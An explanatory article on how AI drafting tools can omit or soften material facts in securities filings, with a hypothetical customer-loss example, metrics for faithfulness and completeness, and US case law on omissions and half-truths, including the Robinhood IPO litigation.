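# Omission of material facts in disclosures drafted by AI

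## What must be disclosed, and where a language model can lose it

Securities disclosure is the publication of the facts investors need to judge a company before they buy its shares or bonds. The Securities Act of 1933 is its foundation in the United States. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, the Act aims to ensure that investors receive financial and other significant information about securities on public sale, and to prohibit sellers from deceiving them. The SEC does not pick good investments, so investors decide for themselves using what companies publish.

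Large language models, which generate text from a request and any accompanying documents, now help to write and summarize these publications. The best-known danger is that a model will make something up, but it can also produce a text in which every sentence is true and a fact that investors need is missing or understated. This is harder to notice than a false statement, because a reviewer who reads only the finished text can't see what was left out or played down.

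### The duty and the documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually referred to by its basic form, Form S-1. It has two parts, according to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024). Part I is the prospectus, the selling document, which the company must deliver to everyone who buys the securities or receives an offer of them. It describes the company's business, financial condition, results, risks and management, and includes audited financial statements. Part II contains exhibits and further information that the company files with the regulator but need not send to investors. Besides the items listed on the form, the company must include any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading, so a drafting tool could fill in every heading and still leave the company in breach.

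Once its shares trade publicly, a company reports on a schedule. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a bulletin from the SEC's investor education office, describes the two main reports, an annual one on Form 10-K and a shorter one on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Two sections matter most here because they are mostly prose. The risk factors set out the most significant risks to the company or its securities, generally in order of importance. In the management's discussion section, management explains the results in its own words and describes any known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect them. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that the annual report is accurate and complete. The SEC does not vouch for it. SEC staff review filings, but the law requires them to review each company's financial statements only once every three years.

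The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), still a proposal at the end of July, would let companies file one half-yearly report instead of the quarterly ones. A fact omitted from one report could then go undisclosed for about six months, until the next report, unless it concerned an event that requires its own prompt filing.

Banks, insurers and brokers with listed shares file the same reports as other listed companies, with some content specific to their business. In its management's discussion, for instance, a bank may cover whether its capital would hold up if interest rates rose. These firms must also make disclosures that ordinary companies do not. Banks publish figures on capital and risk under the international Basel rules, insurers in the European Union publish a yearly report on their solvency, and US brokers give retail customers a short summary of fees and conflicts of interest.

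### One fact on its way to the page

A hypothetical listed software company has $84 million in yearly revenue, 41% of it from one customer, Norvane. On January 20, Norvane writes that it will not renew its contract, which ends on June 30. The company is about to publish its annual report and plans a prospectus for new shares in the spring.

In the US, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures* (Rule 13a-15, eCFR) already requires most listed companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures". These are meant to ensure that information the company must disclose is "recorded, processed, summarized and reported" on time, and that it reaches the executives who decide what to publish. A language model that helps with the draft takes over part of this work, and it can lose Norvane's letter at five points.

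The letter may never reach the model, because it goes to a sales manager while the finance team loads the drafting tool with last year's report, the accounts and the board minutes. Companies lost facts this way long before AI, and a better model would not help. But an AI draft is fluent and looks finished, so people are less likely to think of calling the sales department.

Even if someone adds the letter to the folder, the model may not receive it. Many drafting tools use retrieval software, which splits the documents into passages, scores each by how closely it matches the request, and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones. When the request is to explain the change in revenue, passages about revenue tend to score highest. Norvane's letter refers to "the Agreement" and its expiry, so it may fall below the cut-off.

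Length limits can also cause omissions, because a model that has read the letter but must keep to 300 words has to leave something out. The law sometimes requires a shorter version. Under Item 105 of the SEC's disclosure rules, as FindLaw reproduces it, a company whose risk factors run past 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins and a division director, James Moloney, criticised risk factors themselves in February as excessively long and defensive. They have a point, and most of what a sensible editor cuts deserves to go. But readers of the shortened text can't tell whether a cut removed boilerplate or the loss of the largest customer.

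The fact can also be lost later, when an executive finds the draft alarming and asks for something calmer or closer to last year's wording. The model may then change "Norvane will not renew" to "customers may not renew", which keeps the topic but removes the certainty. Risk factors usually describe what could happen, so an edit that copies their style tends to turn a known fact into a possibility, even when nobody intends it.

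Last, the model can include the fact in the body of the spring prospectus but omit it from the summary at the front. Item 503, which LegalFix reproduces as *§ 229.503*, calls for a brief summary where the prospectus is long or complex, and the summary need not contain all the detail. A buyer who reads only the summary would not learn of the letter.

Small losses add up over the five steps. If each step independently kept a given fact 95% of the time, the fact would survive all five only about 77% of the time. Most checks cover only some of the steps. A reviewer who compares the draft with the passages the retrieval software selected can find what the model cut or reworded, but not a letter missing from those passages. To find that letter, the reviewer has to start from the company's own records.

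### Drafting for the issuer and summarising for the reader

All of this is drafting for the issuer, the company whose securities are on sale. Summarising for the reader happens after the report is published, when an investor or analyst gives it to a model and asks for the main points. Most experiments test this kind of summarising. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies financial analysis that a language model has compressed. A likely reason is that anyone can download a filing, but few researchers can get access to a company's inbox.

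The findings apply only partly to drafting. Cutting for length is much the same task whether the model is summarizing a filing or drafting one. But a fact dropped from a reader's summary is still in the public filing, whereas a fact missing from the filing itself may be unavailable to any investor. An analyst also generally wants to hear bad news, while an issuer may want it played down and may say so in the prompt. Less is known about how issuers use AI. National Law Review's *Emerging Securities Filings and Disclosure Risks* (2025), an article from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, treated it as common knowledge that analysts use AI to read management's discussion, but found it less clear whether companies use AI to write it. Surveys have since begun to address that question.

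### Five terms and three drafts

An omission is important information in the source that is missing from the text based on it. Softening keeps a fact but makes it sound smaller, less certain or merely possible. A hallucination is content in a model's text that the source does not support. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what is in the text, and it can be measured as the share of the text's statements that the source supports. Completeness, which researchers also call recall, is the share of the facts the text should include that it does include.

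Usage varies between authors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a language model to look for hallucinations in summaries of financial texts, and one of its ten categories of hallucination is "Omission of Qualifiers", which means dropping the hedges from a tentative claim so that it becomes definite. The label is defensible because the source does not support the definite claim, but this change is the opposite of softening, which makes a definite fact tentative.

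The Norvane case shows how the terms come apart. Suppose the source consists of four sentences:

1. Revenue rose 12% last year, to $84 million.
2. One customer, Norvane, accounted for 41% of that revenue.
3. Norvane has given notice that it will not renew its contract, which ends on June 30.
4. The company has found no customer to replace Norvane.

A model might produce any of these drafts:

- Draft A: "Revenue rose 12% last year, to $84 million. Norvane, which accounted for 41% of that revenue, will not renew its contract after June 30. The company has signed a customer to replace it."
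- Draft B: "Revenue rose 12% last year, to $84 million. One customer, Norvane, accounted for 41% of that revenue."
- Draft C: "Revenue rose 12% last year, to $84 million. A significant part came from one customer, Norvane. Norvane may not renew its contract, and the company may not have a replacement."

| Draft | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 3 of 4 statements | 3 of 4 facts |
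| B (true but incomplete) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| C (softened) | 4 of 4 on a lenient reading, 2 of 4 on a strict one | 4 of 4 if a mention is enough, 1 of 4 if the fact must keep its full force |

The usual automatic check splits a draft into statements and looks for support for each in the source. It catches draft A because nothing in the source supports the claim about the new customer. It passes draft B because both sentences match the source word for word, although a reader would not learn that the company is set to lose about $34 million in yearly revenue. The check misses this because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) puts it, an omitted fact leaves "no output span to verify".

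Whether Draft C passes depends on how the checker interprets "may". In logic, whatever is certain is also possible, so "will not renew" supports "may not renew" and the sentence passes. In ordinary English, "may not renew" wrongly implies that the matter is still open, and a stricter checker would object. Draft C can also pass a completeness check that only tests whether each topic is mentioned.

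The denominator of faithfulness comes from the draft, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Deleting the last sentence of draft A raises its faithfulness from 3 of 4 to 3 of 3, but the reader still does not learn that Norvane has no replacement. To measure completeness, someone has to list the facts that the draft should contain. Karkehabadi and colleagues test for one fact at a time, and their method does not cover how to choose that fact. The choice is easy with four sentences, but a real company has many thousands of records, most of which belong in no report. For securities, the list depends on which facts are material, meaning roughly those that a reasonable investor would very likely see as significantly changing the total information available.

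### Where research attention has gone

Researchers have put far more work into hallucination. In February 2026 Ehud Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post, reported a quick search of the papers from two leading conferences on language processing. Reiter, a specialist in software that generates text, got these counts:

| Papers searched | Mentioning "hallucination" | Mentioning "omission" |
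|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025 | 96 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2025 | 64 | 1 |

An early 2024 copy of the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, had only about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission, so the imbalance seems to have grown as language models spread.

The count is informal, and the zero may be an undercount. ACL 2025 accepted well over a thousand papers, so 96 hits for such a common word suggest that the search covered only titles or abstracts. It would also miss work that uses another term, such as "coverage" or "recall". But vocabulary alone can't explain a gap of 160 papers to 1. Reiter suspects that researchers prefer the problem they already know how to measure. Checking for hallucination means checking the statements on the page, while checking for omission requires knowing the field and what the reader needs.

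Work on detecting omissions has appeared since, though not much of it concerns securities. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) built a detector for summaries of patients' medical records, where they say evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their detector on summaries of meetings. Legal commentary, like the conferences, has paid more attention to hallucination than to omission. The National Law Review article warns at length that a hallucination could end up in a company's filing, but it uses the word "omissions" only once, in a checklist item about insurance cover.

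## Court decisions: when leaving out a fact breaks the law

Under US law, investors who sue over an omitted fact generally have to show both that the fact was material and that the company had a duty to disclose it. Companies don't have to disclose a fact just because investors would like to know it. Norvane's letter is plainly material, since it ends a contract worth 41% of revenue. Whether omitting it breaks the law depends on the document and what the company wrote in the surrounding text.

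### Which facts are material

The basic test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting stock from the founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. The companies disclosed the stake and the five nominees in the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, but did not disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, and an appeals court ruled in its favor because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important.

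The Supreme Court found that standard too low and held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Shareholders who already knew about the stake and the nominees might have learned little from a job title, so the Court refused to call the omission material without a trial.

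Justice Thurgood Marshall also explained why the bar for materiality should not be too low. Managers who fear being sued over every gap may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". For the same reason, omissions in AI drafts can't be fixed by simply telling the model to include everything. A reader who has to find Norvane's letter among 200 other items may be no better off than if it had been left out.

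Unlike *TSC*, which concerned existing facts, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned an event that might never have happened. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told lower courts to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. Courts can judge probability from board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between the principals, and magnitude from the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

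Suppose that in November, before Norvane's letter, the stock market values the software company at $300 million, and its finance chief thinks losing Norvane would reduce that by $120 million. If the chance of losing Norvane is 10%, the expected cost is $12 million, or 4% of the company's value. Suppose the company also faces a lawsuit that it has a 60% chance of losing, at a cost of $3 million. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $1.8 million, or 0.6% of the company's value, so losing Norvane matters more even though it is less likely. When the letter arrives, the chance of losing Norvane rises to nearly 100%, and the expected cost rises to about 40% of the company's value.

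Courts apply the test using judgment rather than a formula. The Court in *Basic* set no figure above which the product of probability and magnitude makes a fact material, and the probabilities are usually guesses. Judges also consider what investors already know. If all investors already put the chance of losing Norvane at 10%, a sentence confirming it would add little.

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that reports of harm from a drug can be material even when there are too few to be statistically significant. Medical professionals had told Matrixx Initiatives about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, the cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Meanwhile, the company was telling investors to expect strong growth. Matrixx wanted a fixed rule that such reports were immaterial until they reached statistical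 significance. The Court rejected that rule because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. Not every complaint about a drug is material; whether it is depends on the source, content and context of the reports.

Accountants have a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the SEC's staff accepted the 5% figure as a first step but said that relying on it alone has no basis in law. A small misstatement or omission in the accounts can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, masks a change in trend, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or raises the managers' bonuses. A company that told its drafting model to leave out anything under 5% of revenue would be relying on the percentage alone, which the bulletin rejects.

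### When silence is legal

Even a material fact does not always have to be disclosed. Most investor fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC rule that covers statements made in connection with buying or selling securities. It prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make "the statements made" misleading. Investors who sue under it must also prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness.

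The Supreme Court decided how far the ban on omissions goes in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned storage terminals that held, among other liquids, a heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its stock fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303, the SEC requirement to describe known trends and uncertainties in management's discussion, and that this alone supported a claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

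The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the speaker has left out a critical qualification. In the Court's analogy, a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing has made a pure omission, while one who admits only to having had dessert has told a half-truth.

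Moab argued that investors know Item 303 requires companies to disclose all known trends, so when a report mentions none, they conclude that there are none. Many people probably do read reports that way, but the Court held that accepting the argument would leave the words "statements made" in Rule 10b-5(b) with no effect. Investors can still sue if a breach of Item 303 creates a half-truth, and the SEC can act against the breach itself.

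Investors may therefore well have a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) if a model drafting an annual report keeps the sentence about Norvane's 41% share but drops the one about the contract ending. They may have no claim if the model deletes the whole passage about customers, even though that draft tells them less.

### How close the missing fact must be

The Court left open how to recognize a half-truth. Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026), a law firm's note, recounts how the lawyers in *Macquarie* debated this at the hearing. Macquarie's lawyer suggested that a statement can mislead only by leaving out a fact of the same kind, "in both subject matter and specificity". Moab's lawyer thought the omitted fact need only concern the same subject, broadly defined.

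On January 21, 2026, in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Sys. Corp*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, took a position much closer to the company's. By Judge Readler's account, a company with growing debt spun off its loyalty-program business, which executives pitched to investors as healthy, with long-term potential. According to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, the investors complained that the executives had spoken of a stable client base although some clients were considering leaving.

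The court affirmed the dismissal of the suit. It held that a statement cannot be a half-truth when it and the omitted facts are on different "levels of generality". The omitted facts need "a reasonably close fit" to what the company disclosed. Remarks about a stable client base were too general to require the company to disclose news about particular clients.

Katten welcomes the test because it should stop plaintiffs from defining a subject so broadly that any missing fact falls within it. That problem is real, since nearly everything a company does bears on whether it is "healthy". But the test also favors vagueness. Draft B of the Norvane example names the customer and gives its share of revenue, so the notice of non-renewal is closely related to what the sentence says. If an editor or a model replaces that sentence with "We have strong relationships with our customers", the notice is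 less closely related to it. The investors' case becomes weaker even though the draft is less informative, so a company's win in court is poor evidence that its disclosure was complete.

### Section 11 and the required items

The law is stricter when a company sells securities to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a registration statement without proving scienter. It has two prongs that make a company liable for omissions. The "required to be stated" prong covers material facts that another rule obliges the company to disclose. The "misleading" prong covers material facts needed to keep the existing statements from misleading readers. A pure omission can therefore violate Section 11, as the justices pointed out in *Macquarie*, but only under the first prong.

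In *Sodha v. Golubowski* (2025), the Robinhood case, Judges Smith and Rawlinson apply both prongs at length. One sentence in the opinion swaps the two prongs' definitions, though the rest of the analysis has them right. The court staff's summary at the front repeats the error.

Much of what companies must state comes from Item 303, which requires them to describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income. When the outcome is uncertain, management first asks whether the event is reasonably likely to happen. If it concludes that the event is not, it need not disclose anything. If it cannot tell, it must assume that the event will happen, and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. In November, a management that could not tell whether Norvane would renew would have to assume that it would not.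 Because 41% of revenue was at stake, management would then have to tell investors, two months before the letter came.

Item 105, which covers risk factors, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky and to explain concisely how each one affects them. Item 105 is forward-looking, while Item 303 also covers what has already happened, and this difference mattered for Robinhood.

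### What Robinhood disclosed and what it left out

Robinhood runs a trading app that charges customers no commission. Payments from the firms that execute their trades made up 75% of the company's revenue in 2020 and about 81% in the first quarter of 2021, so its income depends on how much its customers trade.

Robinhood's customers traded very heavily in early 2021. In January, small investors rushed to buy GameStop and other "meme stocks". When that faded, trading in the cryptocurrency Dogecoin boomed until its price collapsed in the spring. Robinhood went public at the end of July at $38 a share, in an offering that International Business Times' *Robinhood's $2.1 Billion IPO Returns To Haunt It* (2026) puts at $2.1 billion. The second quarter had ended four weeks earlier, but the last full results in the registration statement were for the first quarter.

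Those results were spectacular. Total net revenue had risen from about $72 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $318 million a year later, and then to $522 million in the first quarter of 2021. Robinhood also gave estimates for the second quarter. The investors do not allege that any of these figures were false. Their complaint is about other figures, which they say Robinhood had and left out:

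| Subject | In the registration statement | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $546–574 million expected for the second quarter, up 129% on a year earlier at the midpoint | Revenue from stock and options trades fell 34.5% from the first quarter |
| Stock trading | "Relatively flat" compared with a year earlier | Revenue from stock trades fell 61% from the first quarter |
| Monthly active users | 21.3 million expected for June, up 109% on a year earlier | Down 11.6% from May to June, and another 8.5% in July |
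| Cryptocurrency | Record trading in the second quarter, with lower activity since | Trading fell 76% from May to June, and another 57% in July |
| Dogecoin | 34% of cryptocurrency revenue in the first quarter | 62% of cryptocurrency trades in the second quarter |

Together, the two falls in cryptocurrency trading amount to a drop of about 90% between May and July. The figures for active users show how a true number can give the wrong impression. The 21.3 million users in June were twice as many as a year before, but 2.8 million fewer than in May. Robinhood made only the first comparison. An automatic check of each sentence against Robinhood's accounts would have found nothing wrong.

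Robinhood warned investors more directly than many companies do. It wrote that trading had been particularly high in the first two months of the second quarter, had then returned to levels "more in line with prior periods", and had stayed there into July. It expected revenue to be lower in the third quarter than in the second and growth rates to decline, possibly significantly. It also warned that weaker demand for Dogecoin could hurt the business. It did not give the size of the fall. When Robinhood reported its third-quarter results in October, revenue was down 35% from the second quarter, cryptocurrency revenue was down 78%, and the stock fell by about 10%.

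### The Ninth Circuit's ruling and the dissent

A federal district judge dismissed the case against Robinhood in January 2024. The judge reasoned that a company going public had to disclose results from an unfinished or unreported quarter only if they were extraordinary by its own historical standards. This standard resembled another circuit's test in *Shaw v. Digital Equipment* (1996), which requires disclosure if the quarter is an "extreme departure" from what investors could have expected. Robinhood's 2021 figures looked less extraordinary when compared with those from before the boom.

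On August 29, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, revived most of the case by two votes to one. Smith, writing for the majority, accepted that materiality and the duty to disclose are normally separate questions. But they become the same question when a company reports on one period and omits something that happened afterward. The majority found it hard to imagine a material change that would not make the earlier report misleading. Robinhood therefore had to disclose any material information about what had happened since the first quarter.

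The majority rejected the "extreme departure" test because nobody had explained how extreme the departure must be or which figures to look at. It also thought the test led judges to examine a company's figures one at a time, as the district judge had done, instead of looking at the total mix. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had excused companies from publishing internal forecasts, but the majority reasoned that Robinhood's missing figures were actual results, which the company could have published without speculating.

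The majority held that Item 303 requires a company to disclose known "events" and "uncertainties" as well as lasting trends. It refused to adopt a rule, favored by some district judges in New York, that a trend must last at least two months. Companies must also quantify the effects as far as is reasonably practicable. Robinhood's statement that revenue would be "lower" might not meet that requirement.

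The investors lost on Item 105. They argued that Robinhood had presented harm that had already happened as a risk. All three judges held that this does not by itself violate Item 105. They reasoned that an investment is risky because of what may still happen, and Robinhood had described that. Smith added that presenting past harm as a future risk may still violate the "misleading" prong.

The ruling does not mean that Robinhood broke the law. At this early stage of the case, judges assume that the investors' allegations are true, and the majority sent the case back for the district judge to decide whether the missing facts were material.

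Rawlinson dissented on everything except Item 105 and quoted Robinhood's warnings at length. He relied on a 1991 decision about the computer maker Convergent Technologies, whose prospectus was so full of warnings that no investor could have thought its new products were free of problems. Robinhood's investors had similar warnings, and the meme-stock and Dogecoin episodes were among the biggest financial stories of the year. Robinhood also still had 19.5 million active users in July, almost 2 million more than the 17.7 million it had reported for March. Rawlinson read Item 303 as giving companies flexibility over which interim periods to compare, and objected that the majority would make companies liable for short-term fluctuations they might not have known about.

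The worry about unknown fluctuations is weaker than the rest, since the investors allege that Robinhood had the figures, and Item 303 covers only what management knows. The argument from the warnings is much stronger, because an investor who read them knew that trading had dropped and that revenue would also fall. The majority left the district judge the hard question of how much the missing percentages would have added.

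### The arguments before the Supreme Court

Robinhood appealed. Its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* argues that Section 11 requires an omission to be both material and misleading, and that the Ninth Circuit dropped the second requirement for all interim results. The brief contends that an accurate statement about last quarter implies nothing about this one. It adapts an analogy from the Supreme Court, arguing that telling your parents you had cake last night tells them nothing about what you are eating today.

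They also argue that the ruling would overload investors with unreliable data and force companies to make snap judgments in the busiest weeks before an offering. Robinhood adds that it would also win under the "extreme departure" test, though it prefers a different rule.

Scott+Scott's *Respondents' Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed for the investors, answers that this is an ordinary half-truth case because Robinhood published the favorable second-quarter figures and held back the unfavorable ones. The brief denies that the Ninth Circuit created a duty to disclose all material interim data. It notes that the appeals court in New York has applied the usual materiality standard to interim results for years without causing a surge in lawsuits, and companies have won several of its interim-results cases.

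Robinhood reads the Ninth Circuit's opinion more accurately than the investors do. Smith told the district judge that if the investors adequately alleged materiality, they had also adequately alleged a duty to disclose, which leaves no separate question about whether anything was misleading. But the investors are closer to the facts. The cake analogy fits a company that reports only its first quarter, whereas Robinhood also reported selected figures for the second. The Supreme Court could reject the Ninth Circuit's rule and still let the investors argue that those figures were a half-truth.

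The Court agreed on November 13, 2026 to hear the case. The Trump administration had urged it to do so and supports Robinhood's position, according to the Reuters report *US Supreme Court to consider lawsuit over Robinhood's 2021 IPO* (Chung, 2026). Reuters expects a ruling by the end of June 2027.

The outcome of Robinhood's case will affect what data a company has to give a drafting model. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, last quarter's accounts are not enough, because a material fact may be in a sales dashboard updated yesterday. If Robinhood wins, a company could leave out more of the newest data, but it would still have to check whether the figures it publishes are misleading without the rest.

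### The SEC's plans to require less

The SEC wants to cut what companies must file, even as courts argue over what companies must add. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, issued a statement on reforming Regulation S-K, the rules that include Items 303 and 105. The proposal to allow half-yearly reports followed on May 5. The SEC was still reviewing parts of Regulation S-K when Robinhood filed its reply that month.

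Robinhood argues that the Ninth Circuit's rule would make half-yearly reporting pointless, because companies would have to disclose material interim results anyway. This argument seems overstated for companies that are not selling new securities, since Section 11 applies only to registration statements. Robinhood's lawyers reply that Rule 10b-5 has nearly the same wording and that Item 303 also applies to periodic reports, so the duty would extend beyond registration statements.

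The SEC can rewrite Item 303, but it cannot change how a court interprets Section 11. If the SEC shortens its list of required items, fewer omissions will break the law on their own. The ban on half-truths will stay the same because it depends on what the company chooses to say. A checklist of required items could therefore get shorter, but comparing each statement with the facts that would change its meaning would take just as much work.

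### Which omissions each rule covers

If the software company's annual report does not mention Norvane or its customers at all, the company has probably broken Item 303, but investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for the silence alone. If the report gives Norvane's 41% share but omits the notice, investors can sue over the half-truth, though they must also prove scienter. If the same omission appears in the spring registration statement, buyers can sue under both prongs of Section 11 and need not prove scienter.

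| Rule | Where it applies | Does it cover half-truths? | Does it cover pure omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | Yes; in the Sixth Circuit the missing fact must fit the statement reasonably closely | No |
| Section 11, "misleading" prong | Registration statements | Yes; in the Ninth Circuit a material change since the last reported quarter is enough, until the Supreme Court rules | No |
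| Section 11, "required to be stated" prong | Registration statements | Yes, if another rule requires the missing fact | Yes, if another rule requires the missing fact |
| Item 303 | Management's discussion, in registration statements and periodic reports | Yes, if the missing fact is a known trend or uncertainty reasonably likely to have a material effect | Yes, on the same condition; for periodic reports the SEC can act, but investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) |
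| Item 105 | Risk factors | Only if a material risk is missing; in the Ninth Circuit, calling past harm a future risk is not enough | Yes, if the missing fact is a material risk |

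## Enforcement records: softened wording and liability for an AI draft

A company that writes "customers may not renew" after its largest customer has given notice may be easier to sue for fraud than one that doesn't mention its customers at all, because it has made a statement that a court can find misleading. The best-known US rulings on such wording involve companies that warned of possible data breaches after one had already happened.

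### Warnings about past events

In 2018 Google learned that a bug in its social network, Google+, had potentially exposed users' private data for three years. Senior executives, including Sundar Pichai, reviewed a memo about it, according to the legal research service Midpage, and Google decided not to tell the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors in general terms that security problems could hurt the business. According to Cooley PubCo (2021), Alphabet repeated those warnings by reference in a quarterly report filed after the discovery and stated that there were "no material changes to our risk factors". The next quarterly report did not mention the bug either. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in October, and Alphabet's stock fell.

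A district judge dismissed the investors' suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), holding that the two quarterly reports plausibly left out facts needed to keep them from misleading. The court also found scienter adequately alleged but upheld the dismissal of claims over Alphabet's other statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investors Win Revival of Google+ Security Flaw Suit* (2021). Companies usually start a quarterly report from the previous one, so an AI drafting tool that follows this template could easily repeat "no material changes," the wording at issue in Alphabet's reports.

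Facebook's case began when about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz app that also collected data about their friends. The app's maker sold some of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Investors alleged in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Facebook's leaders knew the firm held more than 40 million user profiles. Facebook's annual report for 2016 still described the misuse of user data as something that "could" happen. When newspapers published the fuller story in March 2018, the stock fell nearly 7% in a day.

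In the Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the majority held that the investors had adequately alleged that these warnings were false, because the misuse had already occurred. One judge dissented on this point, reading the warnings as being about harm to Facebook's business, and no such harm was known when Facebook filed the report. They disagreed over which event "could" refers to. For example, the sentence "improper access could harm our reputation" was out of date if the risk is the improper access, but still accurate if the risk is the damaged reputation.

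The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. The Sixth Circuit had leaned toward the opposite view in an unpublished 2015 opinion about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors are forward-looking and so do not describe past events. "Customers may not renew" is harder to defend than Facebook's wording, because the notice is the event that the sentence presents as uncertain.

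Back in the district court, Facebook argued that nobody trying to deceive the market would do it through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge rejected this in February 2026, because the purpose of annual and quarterly reports is to inform the market. The argument would not be obviously stronger if a language model had drafted the filing. Facebook also relied on a ruling in favor of a company that had left details out of a press release. The judge distinguished that ruling partly because Facebook's investors had alleged misstatements, "not omissions". So an edit that turns a known fact into a possibility may expose a company to more liability than deleting the topic, even though readers of the softened version at least know there is something to ask about.

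### The SEC's orders of October 2024

The SEC applied similar reasoning to four technology companies that were hacked in connection with an attack on SolarWinds, a software supplier. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* groups the orders by how the companies worded their disclosures. Unisys and Check Point kept generic, hypothetical risk factors after learning of real breaches. Avaya and Mimecast told investors about their breaches but left out details that the SEC considered material, including the kind of code the hackers had taken from Mimecast.

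| Company | What it knew | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A bug had potentially exposed Google+ users' private data for three years | "No material changes to our risk factors" |
| Facebook | Cambridge Analytica had obtained user data improperly | Misuse of data "could harm our business and reputation" |
| Unisys | Hackers had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk |
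| Avaya | Hackers had reached emails and at least 145 files in its cloud storage | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails |

The entries for Alphabet and Facebook are investors' allegations, and those for Unisys and Avaya are SEC findings in settled cases. Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures* lists the penalties: $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast. The legal theory matters more than these sums, which are small for companies of this size. The SEC charged all four with negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors.

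Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, objecting that the SEC was treating victims of a crime as perpetrators and using hindsight to demand immaterial details. They argued that because risk factors are hypothetical by nature, aggressive enforcement would push companies to fill them with trivial incidents. Their dissent is more persuasive for Avaya and Mimecast, which had disclosed their breaches, than for Unisys, which described breaches as hypothetical after suffering two. All four companies settled, so no court tested whether a reasonable investor would have cared, even in Unisys's case.

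The SEC has since moved toward the dissenters' position. It had also sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, but a judge threw out most of that case in 2024. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced that the agency was dropping the rest "in the exercise of its discretion" and that this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* nevertheless reads the decision as a retreat from aggressive enforcement over cyberattacks. Mondaq cites a count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research in which new SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries fell by 30%.

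SEC chairman Paul Atkins also wants to narrow risk factor disclosures. In remarks quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he argued that companies could focus on their distinctive risks if they did not have to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" for fear of lawsuits. One idea is to publish the risks common to most companies separately from the annual report. Another is a safe harbor, a rule that, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, would protect companies from liability for failing to disclose the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies".

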